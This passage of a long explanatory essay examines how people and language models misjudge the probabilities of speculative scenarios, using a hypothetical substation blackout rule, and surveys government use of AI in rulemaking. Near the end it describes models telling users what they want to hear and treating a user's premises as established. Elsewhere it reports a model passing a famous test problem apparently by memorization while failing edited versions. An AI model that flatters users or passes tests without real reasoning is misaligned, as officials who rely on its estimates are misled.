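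There is also some evidence about unpleasant outcomes, which are more like disasters than a kiss is. In a 1975 experiment, people's heart rates as they waited for an electric shock were about the same whether the shock had a 50% or a 100% chance of coming. But heart rate doesn't show what policy someone would recommend. Sunstein, whose explanation of the precautionary principle's appeal relies partly on probability neglect, published an experiment closer to regulation in 2002. He asked law students how much they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer, which he described either plainly or in gruesome detail. The students offered more after the gruesome description. A tenfold difference in the risk changed their offers by much less than ten times after either description, so emotion can't be the whole explanation.

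People seem to have trouble telling small probabilities apart even when they aren't frightened, as the jurors in Wilkinson's fingerprint example did. That is a better-supported reason for an agency to worry about how its readers will interpret 0.81% and 6.25%. The agency could print the expected losses beside the percentages, because $137 million and $1.06 billion are harder to confuse.

### The evidence against a general vividness effect

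In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that vivid, concrete information influences people more than abstract information. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments two years later and found little support for the claim. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, concluded that vividness often had no effect on people's attitudes, but sometimes made a message more persuasive and sometimes less. Thirty years later, Blondé and Girandola (2016) combined the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis and still called the effects "elusive" in its title.

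The best-known special case is the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one named person than to a large group known only from statistics. In a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, participants who had just earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 to a charity after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found in a 2016 meta-analysis that the effect was very small on average, with a correlation of 0.05. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. Their participants made only hypothetical donations, so the original result could still hold for real money, but it is too uncertain to base a rule on.

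Most of this research measured attitudes or donations, not probabilities, so it doesn't undermine the conjunction fallacy or the finding that explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Psychologists have found both effects with many different questions. The research does cast doubt on the idea that any colourful scenario will mislead an analyst. A photograph of a dark city may not change an engineer's estimate of the chance of a blackout, even if a dull sentence that gives a plausible cause would raise it.

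### When detail corrects an omission

The experiments show that people give different estimates for the same event when it is described differently, but they usually do not show which estimate is closer to the truth. The forecasters in Istanbul who gave 0.14% may have been too low because they had overlooked a possible invasion of Poland. Neither the invasion nor the break in diplomatic relations happened in 1983, but a single year provides little evidence about probabilities below 1%.

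People overlook possibilities that nobody describes to them. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed some of the main branches, people should have moved all of the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. A regulator who refuses to read speculative scenarios would be prone to underestimate the possibilities they describe in the same way.

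Detail can also lead to overestimates. Naming the four outcomes led the doctors in Tel Aviv to give every one a higher probability than published frequencies supported. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warn that they can be highly misleading as the main way to estimate a probability. One of their reasons is that people judge an outcome that follows from a single chain of likely steps to be more likely than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways.

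This warning applies to both sides in the substation dispute. The objector's story may seem more probable than it is, while the total risk from a common design may seem lower than it is because nobody has described most of the ways it could fail. Suppose the four-step scenario has a probability of 0.81%, and 20 other routes to the same loss have a probability of 0.1% each. If no two can happen together, the total is 2.8%. An agency that halved the 0.81% to correct for the story's persuasiveness, and ignored the other routes, would estimate about a seventh of that total.

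### Remedies that researchers have tested

In one version of the health survey, 147 students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one. Tversky and Kahneman found that 65% gave the second group a higher figure than the first. They then changed the wording, which was one of the simplest changes made to a conjunction question and the most successful.

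| Version of the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

An agency could ask engineers to imagine 100 industries that had adopted a common design, then estimate how many of them lost their rival designs and, of those, how many then had a flaw go unnoticed for decades. This makes it easier to see that each group is part of the one before it. But the 100 men in the survey were easy to imagine as real people, while nobody has a list of 100 comparable industries.

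Another remedy is to consider the opposite. In earlier experiments cited by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people who said they were absolutely certain of an answer were wrong about 20% of the time. Hirt and Markman list the 1980 study among several in which considering the opposite reduced overconfidence or similar errors. In their own experiment, they found that the alternative doesn't have to be the opposite. Six groups of students each explained one possible relationship between risk-taking and success and then a different one. Their average ratings ranged from 8.24 to 8.93, close to the 8.24 of students who had explained nothing. Explaining why risk-taking would make no difference worked about as well as explaining the reverse relationship.

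This remedy removed the effect of the first explanation but did not lead the students to the right answer. The data contained no relationship, yet students who had explained nothing still estimated a correlation of 0.32, probably because they already believed that good firefighters take risks. Similarly, two engineers who share a mistaken belief about how testing works could compare scenarios at length and keep that belief.

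A later experiment by Hirt and Markman found that how well the remedy worked depended on how plausible the alternative seemed, so a token alternative that nobody takes seriously would not be enough. The storm scenario that supporters of the substation rule can offer is probably plausible enough. Schwarz's result also suggests asking for a few good counterarguments instead of a dozen, because someone who struggles to find the last few may conclude that the original scenario is sound.

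Most evidence that starting from base rates helps comes from forecasting tournaments. Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved people's Brier scores by 6% to 11% in a tournament for US intelligence. The training also covered other techniques, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from base rates. The tournament's questions also had answers within months or a few years, and forecasters with this training would still have to decide which industries to compare with substations.

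At least one simple remedy, making text harder to read, has failed. In a 2007 experiment, 41 people solved logic problems in either a clear font or a hard-to-read one. Those with the hard-to-read font got 64% of the moderately hard problems right, compared with 42% for the others, apparently because the effort made them think more carefully. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,935 people and found practically no difference between the groups.

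### From the laboratory to the policy office

Expertise only partly protects people from these errors. The Istanbul forecasters worked in industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their jobs. The doctors were judging the kind of patients they treated. Training in statistics helped when the logical relation was easy to see. On the percentage version of the health survey, 28% of advanced Stanford students who had taken statistics made the error, compared with 65% of students without that training. But Tversky and Kahneman found that people with statistical training did about as badly as everyone else when each person saw only one version of a question about someone's job and interests.

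Wording can also affect decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did, although both versions gave the same symptoms and included a statement that many diagnoses were possible.

None of these experiments reproduced the work of a policy analyst, who may have months to study a rule, colleagues who disagree and officials who will review the result. Regulatory impact analyses also call for explicit numbers, which should make some contradictions easier to notice. But an analyst who estimates a sixty-year risk never learns whether the estimate was right, whereas doctors eventually find out what was wrong with many of their patients. Tversky and Kahneman also chose questions that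 were likely to produce errors, so an agency cannot use the error rates from their experiments to estimate how often its own staff will make such mistakes.

Analysts can therefore reasonably be expected to make the same kinds of error, but not necessarily errors of the same size. An agency that cut every scenario's probability to a third because of the Istanbul result would apply a correction from one question about diplomacy to a question about electrical equipment. It could instead test its own staff by asking half of the engineers to estimate the probability of the full blackout scenario and the other half to estimate the probability of the outcome alone, before anyone discusses the case. A large gap between the two groups' estimates would suggest that the wording matters, although with only a dozen engineers it could easily be due to chance.

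## Experiments on how language models judge speculative scenarios

An agency can test an AI advisor far more thoroughly than it can test a dozen engineers. A language model normally starts each conversation afresh, so a researcher can ask it two versions of a question hundreds of times and compare the answers. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, often with problems borrowed from the experiments on people. The results differ widely between models, so a finding about one model is weak evidence about another.

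### The chance of success and the chance of failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, described 60 situations from daily life, business and public policy to 16 models of the GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 generation. They asked each model for the chance that things would turn out well and, in a separate conversation, for the chance that they would not. As in the consistency check for opposites, the two answers should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama measure the departure with a figure they call skew:

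skew = chance of success − (100 − chance of failure).

GPT-5.4, for example, gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing. The skew is 72 − (100 − 20), or −8. Cho and Koshiyama read a positive skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Fourteen of the models had positive average skews, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The two exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7.

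These figures show that the models contradict themselves, but they don't show optimism. The formula is the same as

chance of success + chance of failure − 100,

which treats success and failure alike. If GPT-5.4 had given the student a 20% chance of passing and a 72% chance of not passing, the skew would still have been −8. A positive skew means that the two chances add up to too much, and it can't show which of them is too high. Average answers from a pilot with six of the models make the problem visible.

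| Model | Average chance of success | Average chance of failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models gave failure a higher average probability than success. Cho and Koshiyama invented the scenarios, so there are no outcomes to check these estimates against.

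The contradictions still matter to an agency because changing suppliers could change its analysis. On ten public policy cases, such as a congestion charge or rural broadband, GPT-5.4 had a skew of +11.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a skew of −11.6. A developer's training choices also affect skew. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This training lowered the skew of all five Qwen models, from Alibaba, and raised the skew of all four Llama models, from Meta.

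### Added context, base rates and warnings

Cho and Koshiyama also added a single encouraging or discouraging sentence to each situation. For example, one version might mention that a company's founder has ten years of industry experience, and the other that the founder has never run a start-up. The average gap between the two versions was 20.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

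Some movement is reasonable, since a founder's experience is relevant evidence, and the study has no standard for how far an estimate should move. But it does show how much the estimate depends on which facts the writer includes. In the substation case, 20 points is the difference between 30% and 50% per step, so an objector and a supporter could both give the advisor only true facts and get expected losses that differ almost eightfold.

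The skew disappeared when the description stated a base rate. When told that a programme accepts 25% of applicants, every model gave an applicant a 25% chance. This tests reading more than judgment, and it gives whoever supplies the figure considerable influence over the estimate. If a commenter on the substation rule supplies a base rate drawn from a badly chosen set of industries, an advisor may repeat it.

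Warnings helped less. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and that it should correct for this, which lowered its average estimate from 49.5% to 46.0%. They count this as removing about a third of the skew, but the fraction is rough because it compares a change in the average estimate with a figure that adds two estimates. A warning about optimism may also have been the wrong one for this model, since it gave failure a slightly higher average chance than success.

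Prompts against bias worked no better on older models. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts against several kinds of bias on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. The prompts made the models much less likely to favour whichever answer came first, but they lowered accuracy by 4.4 points in judgment tasks such as anchoring (being influenced by an irrelevant number). *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) modestly reduced biases in models from 2023 and 2024 by telling them to act as a rational investor. Adding further useful information to that instruction did not reduce the biases. Before relying on a warning, an agency should therefore test it on its own advisor.

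### Standard problems and edited ones

Language models seem to commit the conjunction fallacy, rating two events together as more probable than one of them alone, less often than people do. Five of the models in OptimismBench, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, did so in 0% to 10% of cases. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments showed the fallacy, compared with 58.5% of people's.

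Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev 1.13.0, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text. In the standard problem, Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. It chose correctly in all 500 runs. On an edited version with the same logic, it chose wrongly in all 500 runs, with an average confidence of about 95%.

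An obvious explanation is that Jev had memorized the standard problem, which is one of the most famous questions in psychology. Many articles and textbooks print it with the answer, so a model trained on them could answer correctly without applying the rule of probability. Imperatrice and colleagues say that their results do not establish this. The edited version may have made the added detail more tempting, as some versions do for people.

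The 500 runs are also weaker evidence than they sound, because they repeat one question and the model gave nearly the same answer each time. The researchers' follow-up with 30 new conjunction problems is a better guide. Jev was wrong in 54% of those runs. It got nine problems wrong every time and eleven right every time, and on two others its accuracy was either 0% or 100%, depending on which answer came first. Jev is a specialised model built for speed, so a general model such as GPT-5.4 could do much better. But the results are a good reason to distrust high scores on published tests.

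Bini and colleagues asked language models ten standard questions about beliefs from the psychology literature. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered all ten correctly. The newer model may have reasoned better, or it may have been better at recognising the questions. An agency choosing a model as an advisor would learn more by writing its own test problems about electrical equipment and keeping them unpublished.

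Jev's probabilities also changed when its choices did not. One test concerned the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people are more willing to finish a bad project if they have already spent money on it. Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 runs, but in the original version of the problem, the earlier spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7%. Scoring only the choice would not reveal this shift. A shift of this size could be decisive in a cost-benefit analysis, since a six-point rise in the probability of a $17 billion loss adds about $1 billion to the expected loss.

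In a problem closer to regulation, one programme removed a single risk completely and another prevented more harm in total. The order of the options affected the results: Jev chose the programme that prevented more harm in 99.6% of runs when it was listed last and in 65.6% when it was listed first.

### How new evidence moves an estimate

Another part of OptimismBench strengthened the evidence for or against an outcome in four steps, which should keep moving a model's estimate in the same direction. In English, the estimates of five models moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons, and the rate reached 47% for Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese. Random answers would move the wrong way about half the time. Some of these reversals may be noise, because answers vary from run to run and some steps may have added little evidence. But the same models made few conjunction errors, so a model that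 follows one rule of probability may still break another.

An analyst who gives an advisor a new record of a long-hidden flaw therefore can't assume that the advisor will raise its estimate for the third step. It would be worth asking the question several times with the record and several times without.

The source of the evidence matters too. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. Jhang then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely, introducing it with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The study covered 15 set-ups, including gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

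When the sentence was presented as something learned, it moved the average estimate 16 to 29 points in the expected direction. When it was presented as hearsay, it moved the estimate 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the 15 set-ups. Some discount is sensible because an anonymous speaker may be wrong. Nobody knows whether this discount is the right size, since the test material records only the direction in which each sentence should move an estimate. In several set-ups, the hearsay version also moved more estimates in the wrong direction, which is harder to defend as caution.

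Writers can easily exploit this in public comments on a proposed rule. "Engineers have found flaws that stayed hidden for thirty years" and "a commenter says that engineers have found such flaws" describe the same comment. If an advisor summarises thousands of comments and drops the phrase "a commenter says", it may give the claim too much weight when answering later questions.

### Verbal probabilities and several estimates

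Advisors often write "possible" or "unlikely" instead of a number. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what such words mean as percentages and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and included Claude 4.5 and several small open models. Their answers ranked the words in the same order as people's but were higher for most words. The largest gap was for "possible", which was about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

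If an advisor calls every step of the blackout scenario "possible", reading the word as 51% gives the scenario a probability of 6.8%, while reading it as 37% gives 1.9%. Petridis and colleagues tested the words without any context, so an advisor writing about substations may use them differently. They also found weak evidence that models raise the probabilities of negative words such as "unlikely" more than those of positive ones, but testing 19 models wasn't enough to settle the question.

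In a further test, the researchers gave a model a number and asked for a matching word, then separately asked the same model what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by an average of 4.5 points. Llama 3 8B's differed by 27.7 points, a larger error than always answering 50 would produce. Even an average error of 4.5 points is almost as large as the gap between 0.81% and 6.25%, so the simplest precaution is to ask for the number and keep it in the document.

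Asking for several estimates at once has also had disappointing results. Requiring a model to give five figures, with a weight for each, is meant to make it consider more than its first guess. In the hearsay study, when Jhang asked for a single figure, models often gave 5% or less, or 95% or more. Asking for five reduced the share of these extreme answers in all 15 set-ups. This is useful if the extreme answers come from overconfidence. But when a blackout has a probability below 1%, the correct answer is extreme, and a method that moves answers towards the middle could make the estimate worse.

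In the separate study of this format, Jhang fixed 45 tests in advance, covering anchoring, hindsight, conjunctions and preference for the status quo. The models again included gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Eleven tests confirmed an effect, though not all of those tests concerned the format. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum size set beforehand, and it was harmful. Once told that an event had happened, the open model gpt-oss-120b should have given it a probability of 100%, but its answers were about ten points further from 100% when it had to give five estimates. In a later experiment, merely asking for weights raised three kinds of error by about 2 to 4 points.

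Asking a model for several estimates instead of one often makes almost no difference to the result. gpt-6.1-sol gave a 2% chance that a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. All five came from a single answer, so their spread can't replace independent opinions.

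### Why 241 models agree on 10%

Most of these tests use small invented situations. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, instead asked about an actual long-range risk, the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. On 6 November 2026, Kauk put the question to 241 models from 33 developers, nearly every general-purpose model available through one commercial service.

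| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

Kauk gives good reasons for rejecting the view that this represents 241 opinions in favour of 10%, more consistent than anything human experts have managed. The question came word for word from the published survey that the 1,321 researchers had answered, so the models had probably seen it and its results during training. When the models explained their answers, 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. The models also share much of their training text, and their developers use similar methods to shape answers to sensitive questions.

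A standard formula shows how quickly shared sources reduce the value of extra opinions. If n estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, they are worth as much as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.1, that is fewer than ten. With a correlation of 0.5 it is two. Nobody can measure the correlation for this question, because that would require knowing the right answer, but for models that have read the same surveys it is unlikely to be small.

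The models' close agreement is also partly due to the method. A model's figure in the comparison is usually the average of five answers, whereas each researcher answered once. Almost half of the variation in single answers came from asking the same model again.

Some results are harder to explain as repetition of published estimates. Expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. The more expensive models may have a better understanding of the technology, or they may have absorbed more of what worried experts have written. Newer models agreed more closely with one another but did not give higher estimates, and letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still answer 10%,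 which could separate these explanations.

An analyst who already has the researchers' survey gains very little evidence from the models' agreement, although 10% could still be right. The models might disagree much more about the blackout, because there is no survey to copy.

### Unstated priorities in a recommendation

An advisor that recommends for or against a policy also has to weigh one kind of mistake against another. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, found a way to measure this in medicine. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate conversations, how likely each patient was to need emergency care and whether to send the patient to an emergency department. If a missed emergency is k times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a consistent advisor sends everyone whose probability is above

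1 ÷ (1 + k).

When k is 10 the threshold is about 9%, and when k is 1 it is 50%. The researchers compared each model's probabilities with its recommendations to work out the k that best fitted its behaviour. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of DeepSeek V4.

When models were given no instructions about priorities, k varied widely between them, and even between reasoning levels of the same model. Yamin and colleagues think this explains much of the poor performance of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reported to run on GPT-5-mini, which had recognised only 48% of clear emergencies in an earlier study. GPT-5-mini's own probabilities separated emergencies from other cases very well. When the researchers told the model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%,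 with no increase in needless visits. They could not test the service itself, because that version is no longer available, and a difference in priorities does not explain all of its missed emergencies.

The same ambiguity affects policy advice. Suppose two advisors both give the blackout a 2% chance. One treats a missed disaster as 10 times as bad as a needless rejection of the rule, so it recommends adoption. The other treats it as 100 times as bad, which puts its threshold for rejection just below 1%, so it recommends rejection. The agency might conclude that the advisors disagreed about the evidence.

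Stating the priority helps some models more than others. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely. The Claude models moved in the right direction but less than the instruction implied, and GPT-5-mini without reasoning hardly moved. Yamin and colleagues also suggest setting the threshold from cases that doctors have already reviewed, which corrects for a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low. An agency has no reviewed set of sixty-year scenarios, so it would have to state its priorities and largely trust the model's probabilities.

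### Simulating the effects of advice

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, went further and built a system that writes speculative scenarios about its own advice. It works in five steps:

1. A model answers a user's request.
2. A second model, which may be a copy of the first, lists events that could follow if someone acted on the answer, then events that could follow from those.
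3. It marks each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and its timing as days, months or years away.
4. It picks the most important events, identifies groups of people they would affect, and describes each group's likely concerns.
5. The first model rewrites its answer in light of these concerns.

The system used Vicuna and GPT-4o-mini, both far behind current models. GPT-4o compared the system's answers with those from other methods on three existing sets of safety tests. It rated the system's answers better in at least 92% of cases on one set, but in only 50% to 61% on a set with long and deliberately misleading requests. Sun and colleagues also created a test of 100 requests that look harmless but could lead to harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the requests and a person checked them. On this test, the system improved on the alternatives by more than 20%.

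High scores on these tests show that thinking about consequences first leads a model to give answers that another model rates as safer. One model wrote the harmful possibilities, a second predicted consequences, and a third judged the results. No one compared the predictions with real outcomes, so the scores are not evidence that the predicted events would happen. An answer that mentions more dangers could score higher simply because the judging model favors caution.

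The paper includes one real case, the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Without giving names or dates, the researchers described an engineer who wants software that recognises an emissions test and temporarily adjusts the engine. The first answer offered to help. After the simulation predicted investigations and public anger, the revised answer advised strongly against the scheme. But the scheme is so distinctive, and newspapers covered it so widely, that GPT-4o-mini could easily have recognised it. The researchers also chose a case they knew had ended badly.

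A convincing test would also need to include past decisions that turned out well. Suppose 5 of 100 old regulations had serious consequences nobody expected. A system that predicts disaster for all 100 would catch all five but raise 95 false alarms. To keep the outcomes out of the model's training data, the researchers would have to use decisions made after its training ended, which would limit the test to effects that appear within a few years.

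Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not model the uncertainty in a chain of events. This is a serious limitation for policy analysis, because a chain of likely steps can still be improbable as a whole. Of the errors they catalogued in the predicted chains, 72% were causal inconsistencies. An agency could still use such a system to collect possibilities its staff had missed, and the staff could then look for evidence on each step.

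### Small probabilities, distant events and vividness

Apart from Kauk's survey, these experiments do not test anything close to the kind of estimate the substation rule needs. Cho and Koshiyama chose situations in which a reasonable estimate would lie between 20% and 80%, and most would resolve within months or a few years. They also asked for whole percentages, so a model that judged the blackout to have a 0.81% chance would have had to answer 1%, and one that judged the chance to be 0.16% would have had to choose between 0% and 1%. Jhang's scene descriptions come from captions of ordinary photographs.

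None of these studies makes a long-range policy scenario more vivid while keeping its evidence the same. The extra sentences in OptimismBench come closest, but they add facts. Some prompts in *CogBias* include a statement that vivid events feel more frequent than they are, but leave the situation itself unchanged. The research on people suggests that a plausible cause raises estimates more reliably than colourful detail does, and it would be useful to know whether this is also true of language models.

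An agency could test at little cost whether added detail changes the probabilities its own AI advisor gives. It could write three versions of each scenario with the same outcome: a plain one, one that adds dark streets and hospitals on emergency power, and one that adds a plausible cause. It would ask for each probability in a new conversation and allow decimals. It would do the same for scenarios in which rejecting the rule leads to disaster. It should use at least thirty scenarios, because Jev was always right on one version of a problem and always wrong on another.

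## How governments use AI in policy analysis, and what developers tell models to weigh

Outsiders can't easily find out whether an agency has an AI advisor or tests it this way. US agencies publish lists of their AI tools, but they don't acknowledge using AI in specific rules. The best-documented uses are mostly clerical, such as sorting public comments, and none of them involves estimating costs and benefits or forecasting long-range effects.

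### Confirmed uses, plans and guesses

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to classify commenters on a proposed rule as supportive, opposed or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents, which carry out several steps with little supervision, to sort comments by category and sentiment. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an excerpt from a Bloomberg article, takes the Transportation example from the department's AI plans, so that example is weaker evidence of daily use.

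Ascher's essay, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, mentions bolder projects. In 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. The Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to write proposed rules with Google's Gemini. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents, but its report doesn't show that the tool's output determined what happened to any particular rule.

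In 2025 the UK government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Officials also analysed the responses by hand, and the government reported that the results were nearly identical. That same year, the United Arab Emirates announced a more ambitious plan to have AI help write and amend laws and track their effects on the population and the economy.

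| Government body | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | Classify comments as for, against or neutral | In use |
| US Department of Transportation | Sort comments by category and sentiment | In use, according to its AI plans |
| UK and Scottish governments | Find themes in consultation responses | Tested against officials' own work |
| US Treasury | Find rules to rescind, draft documents | Agency has reported the tool |
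| US Department of Transportation | Write proposed rules | Reported plan |
| DOGE | Rescind half of federal regulations | Proposal |
| United Arab Emirates | Draft laws and track their effects | Announced plan |

Only the last of these projects comes close to predicting what a policy will do, and tracking a law's effects after it passes is easier than forecasting them sixty years ahead.

A small trial at RAND, a US policy research institute, came closer to using AI as an advisor. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a model that drafted a strategy against violent crime. The model also played stakeholders who criticised the draft and suggested changes. It kept the changes that improved their overall satisfaction, then repeated the process. The result was more detailed and closer to the evidence than a draft from a single request, but RAND considered it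 fit only to start a discussion. The process aimed for the simulated stakeholders' approval, so the trial doesn't show whether the strategy would reduce crime.

Even sorting comments can affect which scenarios an agency considers. Suppose 10,000 people comment on the substation rule, and one of them attaches records of flaws that stayed hidden for thirty years. A tool that classifies comments only by whether they support or oppose the rule would count this as one more objection. If staff read 500 comments at random to check the tool's work, they would have a 5% chance of finding the records.

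### Why undisclosed use is hard to challenge

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, describes why it is hard to get a court to strike down a rule over an agency's improper use of AI, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). A challenger has to know which rule AI helped to write, but agencies don't acknowledge using it, and readers may not recognise AI-written text. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, assuming that officials did their jobs properly unless a challenger has clear evidence that they didn't. The challenger needs evidence to start the case, and usually only the agency has it.

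Dooling accepts that AI and other outside helpers can legitimately assist with rules, but she regards policy decisions as human work. The public has never known which staff members or contractors wrote a given rule. She thinks this was tolerable while people could reasonably assume the agency controlled the writing, and that AI removes the basis for that assumption. Her claim that agencies now use AI to write regulations fits the tools they have reported, but without a leak or an admission, anyone who says AI wrote a particular rule is still guessing.

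Objectors can challenge a bad estimate without knowing who produced it, because courts review the reasons an agency gives. If the agency ignores the engineers' range for the blackout, its document is flawed whether a person or a model wrote it. But suppose the document gives the scenario a probability of 0.81% "in the agency's expert judgement", when the figure came from one answer by a language model. Judges who deferred to this forecast would be relying on expertise that nobody had applied, and the objector would have no way to show this.

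SEJ reports that former federal officials warn courts may overturn actions associated with AI, because agencies must explain their reasoning and nobody can generally trace how most AI systems reach a conclusion. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes mounting concern about the same problem. The risk seems greatest when an agency relies on a model's number and has no reasons of its own. A reviewer can at least ask an engineer to defend an intuition, even though nobody can trace how the engineer arrived at it.

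Freedom-of-information laws sometimes reveal how officials use AI. In 2025 New Scientist used the British law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The US law lets agencies withhold many internal documents written before a decision, so a request for the prompts behind the substation analysis could well fail.

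### Matching the task to the likely error

Ascher derives rules for agencies from three features of language models. Each one makes a model useful for some tasks and unreliable for others.

- Models produce plausible text. They write well, whether or not what they write is accurate.
- They learn from an enormous amount of human writing. They are good at explaining well-known concepts, but may do badly on specific facts that nobody has given them.
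- They generally do as they are told. They are therefore helpful, but they tend to tell users what they want to hear, and during a long conversation they may start treating a user's premise as an established fact.

The last error could decide the substation case. Suppose an official asks what would happen "once all utilities have adopted the common design", and an hour later asks for the probability of the whole scenario. If the model treats the first step as certain, it will multiply three 30% chances instead of four. The answer rises from 0.81% to 2.7%, enough to make the rule fail at a 3% discount rate.

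Ascher argues that agencies should treat a model as a diligent junior employee whose work always needs a manager's review. Staff should ask for objections before conclusions, and reviewers should see the prompts as well as the answers. The more harm a mistake could do, the more senior the reviewer should be. Agencies should also produce no more AI-written text than their staff have time to check. Ascher is therefore very sceptical of proposals, such as DOGE's, to automate most of a rulemaking task.

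For comment summaries, he suggests running a model on the records of past rules and comparing the results with what the agency's staff found at the time, to see how often the model misses a significant comment. Sixty-year forecasts can't be tested this way because there is nothing to compare them with.

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes five principles for policymakers. The last column applies them to the blackout scenario.

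| Principle | What policymakers should do | In the substation case |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Decide what the model is for, and stay able to do the work without it | Engineers make their own estimate of each step |
| Rigour | Check output against original sources and with human experts | Staff can check records of past flaws, but there is no source for the probability in year 60 |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision the model contributed to | The person will have left office long before year 60 |
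| Fairness | Look for groups and ideas that the model under-represents | Future customers cannot comment on the rule |
| Transparency | Disclose the model's use, more fully as it moves from wording to substance | The agency discloses a model's probability in detail, and a grammar check briefly |

The transparency principle would solve much of Dooling's problem if agencies followed it. Fourie and colleagues give an example in their own paper, briefly explaining that a model helped them gather and synthesise sources, drafted the summary table and helped with the final editing. But wording and substance are hard to separate in speculative scenarios. A model asked only to improve the style might change "could possibly disappear" to "would probably disappear". An official could honestly call this a language edit, but a reader might now put the chance of disappearance at 60% instead of 30%, which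 doubles the expected loss.

### Better decisions or better-looking justifications

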